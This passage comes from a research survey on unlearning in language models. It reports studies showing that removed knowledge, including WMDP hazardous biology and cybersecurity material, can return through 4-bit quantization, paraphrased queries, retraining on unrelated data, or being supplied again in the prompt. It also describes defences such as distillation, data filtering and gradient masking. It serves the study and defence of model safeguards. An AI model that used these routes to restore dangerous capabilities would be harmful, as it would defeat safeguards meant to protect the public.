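Forgotten material can also come back without retraining. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that quantization, which lowers the numerical precision of the weights, can recover it. Engineers routinely quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware, so someone could recover the material without intending to.

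Quantization rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ:

rounded weight = Δ × round(*w* / Δ), where Δ = largest weight / 2^(*N* − 1)

*N* is the number of bits used for each weight, and Δ is the gap between adjacent rounded values. If the largest weight in a group is 200, Δ is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 5 to 7. With 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, 5 rounds to 4.7 and 7 rounds to 6.3, so most of the change remains.

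Unlearning usually changes the weights very little, because developers train in small steps and add a retain term. Rounding the weights to 4 bits can therefore make the unlearned model almost identical to a rounded copy of the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of gradient ascent and NPO on the news articles and *Harry Potter* books in MUSE. Methods with some protection for other abilities left an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to remove. After 4-bit rounding, the figure was 83%. This table shows how closely models reproduced the text of the books when given the beginning of a passage, on a scale from 0 to 100:

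| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 |

At 8 bits, both unlearned models still scored below 1. The retrained model's score did not rise at 4 bits because its weights held nothing for the rounding to uncover. Nobody gave the NPO model any more text from the books, so the passages it reproduced must have come from its weights.

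Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better but can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried bigger training steps, applied only to the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. This kept the 4-bit score at 0 with both NPO and gradient ascent, but with gradient ascent the model's score on a test of truthful answers fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

With newer methods, unlearning largely survives rounding on these benchmarks. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 0.9 on the books and 5.8 on the news articles at 4 bits, compared with 14.0 and 20.1 for retrained models. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in a small set of added weights and merges those weights into the model before rounding. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*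 (2026) accounts for rounding during unlearning. But a change big enough to survive rounding may still only hide the material, so a model that passes this test also needs a relearning test.

### Newer methods

A different wording can sometimes reveal what a model has kept. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) tested unlearned models with paraphrases that were not used in training. Gradient ascent, NPO and a related method had suppressed only the wordings they trained on, and between 77% and 87% of the resulting models failed the test. Some of these models had matched a retrained model on the original wordings. Methods that edit the weights more directly generalised to new wordings but damaged other knowledge.

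Retraining on unrelated material can also undo unlearning. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the unlearned models began with 0% accuracy on the forget set. After further training on 1,000 general instructions, most recovered some of the forgotten knowledge. A company that adapts an unlearned model for customer service could therefore bring the material back by accident.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test with newer methods on Llama-3.1-8B. One of these, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. They also tested two additions, called CIR and MCU, that steer the training away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most. These are the results for the WMDP computer security questions:

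| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining on other facts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

After ordinary RMU, retraining restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The best combination of methods kept accuracy after retraining to 31.6%, a few points above guessing, with almost no loss on MMLU. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding only MCU, which Xiao and colleagues introduced, to RMU lowered accuracy after retraining by less than one point.

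Their explanation starts from the observation that a model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activations along the few main directions, which all the forgotten facts share. Retraining on some of the facts reverses those changes for all of them. If activations have a variance of *σ*² along a direction, the share of the change that *T* steps of retraining reverse is approximately

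1 − *e*^(−*cσ*²*T*)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 95% of the change along a main direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it would have reversed only 3%. The formula implies that longer retraining would eventually reverse that change too. Xiao and colleagues argue that it might not, because along minor directions different facts pull the weights different ways and the effects cancel out.

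*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a smaller advance. Models trained with its method relearned TOFU's fictitious authors more slowly than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than fully retrained models. For most methods, the summary in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) still applies. This survey cites research finding that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as training a model to refuse does.

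### Copying the answers into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model trained to behave as if it had never learned something also loses it from its weights. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean and another on English only, which served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained two more models to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One started as a copy of the bilingual model and the other with random weights.

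A formerly bilingual model and one that started with random weights both came to match the English-only model's outputs almost exactly. When Lee and colleagues then retrained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, while the other learned about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore give the same answers when only one of them holds the forgotten material, so no training method that uses only outputs can guarantee its removal.

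Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues used it to remove material. They trained a model to unlearn Korean with an ordinary method, then distilled that model into a network with random weights. The new network learned English from the first model's predictions, which contained little Korean for it to learn.

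Starting with random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights *θ* and repairing them through distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

*N* is random noise and *β* sets its strength. The developer chooses *α* between 0, which leaves the weights as they were, and 1, which replaces them entirely. Higher values require more computation for the repair and make the forgotten material slower to relearn. At its strongest setting, the method made the model about as resistant to relearning as one trained without the material, using 60% to 80% as much computation. The relearning tests lasted up to 500 steps. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas removing the material before training would have required checking all the data.

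Results were weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little distillation, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data. A company with the full data and more computing power might do better.

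The quality of the unlearned model also matters, because the new network copies its faults. *DUET* (2026) found that a model damaged by gradient ascent made a poor teacher. It instead uses a model with instructions in its prompt as the teacher, so that training makes the prompt's effect permanent. But if the student starts as a copy of the original model, Lee and colleagues' result suggests that the knowledge could remain in its weights.

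### Keeping the material out of training

If material is removed from the training data before a model learns it, the model has nothing to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents about dangerous biology. Their filter searched each document for terms from a list. One version discarded every document that contained enough of them, while another passed those documents to a small classifier for a further check. The strictest version discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the models did as well on other subjects as one trained on unfiltered data.

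O'Brien and colleagues noticed that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, well above chance, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

They then retrained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The models were still substantially resistant, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does.

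Teaching the models false biology as well did not help, and it often raised their scores. The false documents may have helped the models guess by making them more familiar with the subject.

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't change a model that already exists. If Dana asks a company next month to remove her number, filtering can help only with the next model. Filtering also depends on recognising the material. The filter may discard useful biology or miss a dangerous paragraph in a document about something else.

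Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than filtering whole documents, and harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), undoing token filtering in the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many as undoing RMU.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The results for models with about a billion parameters were:

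| Method | Increase in error on medical questions before retraining | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before retraining, the model with RMU made the largest errors on medical questions. During retraining, it caught up 14 times faster than the model with suppression. A model's performance immediately after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how long the effect will last.

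Suppression barely affected how well the model predicted general text, but it increased errors on biology questions by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. The benefit grew with model size, from three times as many tokens as filtering in the smallest model to 20 times as many in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the largest model was trained on.

### Confining the material to a removable part

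Labels are never perfect, and a filtered model learns from every dangerous document that the filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, addressed this by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently during training:

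- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved part.
- Some of the text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.
- All other text trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

What the model learns from unlabelled text on the unwanted subject also tends to end up in the reserved part, because the model already handles the subject there. Shilov and colleagues tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part of a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled. Outside the reserved part, the model learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish.

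They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology. To test the result, they retrained it until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had kept the subject.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
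| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking withstood as much retraining as the strict filter but kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. It also reduced the model's general ability by about as much as training with 5% less computation would. This may explain part of the resistance, since a weaker model learns everything more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a filtered model that was equally good at other subjects, the difference in resistance disappeared in the later stages of retraining.

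The developer also gets two models from one training run, one with the biology and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this idea to several subjects, each with its own module that the developer can switch on or off. The developer could then switch the medical module on for a hospital and off for the public.

As with a forget cue, the effect of gradient masking depends on when it is applied. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied it to a model that had already finished its original training. The model still scored 68.4% on WMDP questions after the reserved part was removed. The masking had kept new material out of the ordinary weights but had not moved the knowledge they already held. Removing that knowledge required further training to steer it into the reserved part, followed by a final clean-up.

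The amounts of retraining in these experiments are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues measured how many questions a model answered correctly, while Shilov and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted text. The filtered models also needed very different amounts of retraining, 85 million tokens or more in one experiment and 0.10 million in the other. Part of this difference may be because Glarou and Jaggi searched for the retraining settings that worked fastest against each model, since a weaker attack can make a safeguard look stronger.

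### Putting the material back through the prompt

Even if unlearning removes material from the weights perfectly, a user can supply it again in the context. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has unlearned tigers but retains the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped". A user can explain that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can then reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "big" and "striped" too, but the model needs those concepts to recognise zebras.

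A model trained without any mention of tigers has the same weakness, so no unlearning method can avoid it. The same reasoning applies to a weapon that someone could describe in terms of ordinary chemistry. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter what users ask and what the model answers. They acknowledge that filtering has limits, because a user can split a forbidden request into harmless pieces. Their paper is a conceptual argument and contains no experiments.

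O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and tested models trained on filtered data, along with an unfiltered one, with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, all the models did well. The questions were meant to be easy for anyone who had the abstract, so the result shows that the filtered models could find an answer in a text, but not that they could use the material as an expert would.

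Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped them from answering even when they were given the abstract. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the models and gave them the abstract.

For many other purposes, a model should be able to use forgotten material when a user supplies it. If Dana wants her new number on an invitation, a model that has unlearned the number should still be able to copy it from her message. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats damage to this ability as an overlooked side effect of unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could also rely on this ability to keep dangerous biology out of the weights while giving trusted researchers access to it through a database.

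Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy out of their argument. A stranger who pastes Dana's number into a prompt already has the number, but someone who pastes in a virology paper might not understand it, and the model's explanation could be a real help.

The main reply is that removal still makes misuse harder, because an attacker has to know which documents are relevant and obtain them instead of asking the model. O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the documents, a person could use that tool without the model, so the model may contribute little. Both they and Shilov and colleagues present removal as one of several layers of protection. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be enough for safety, but warn that developers tend to overestimate how hard it is to reach.

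Retraining is also within reach of a determined group. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step test took about 17 hours on two processors. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it without the provider's permission, and the provider can monitor their prompts. Once a developer has published the weights, however, one person can retrain the model and share the result with everyone else.
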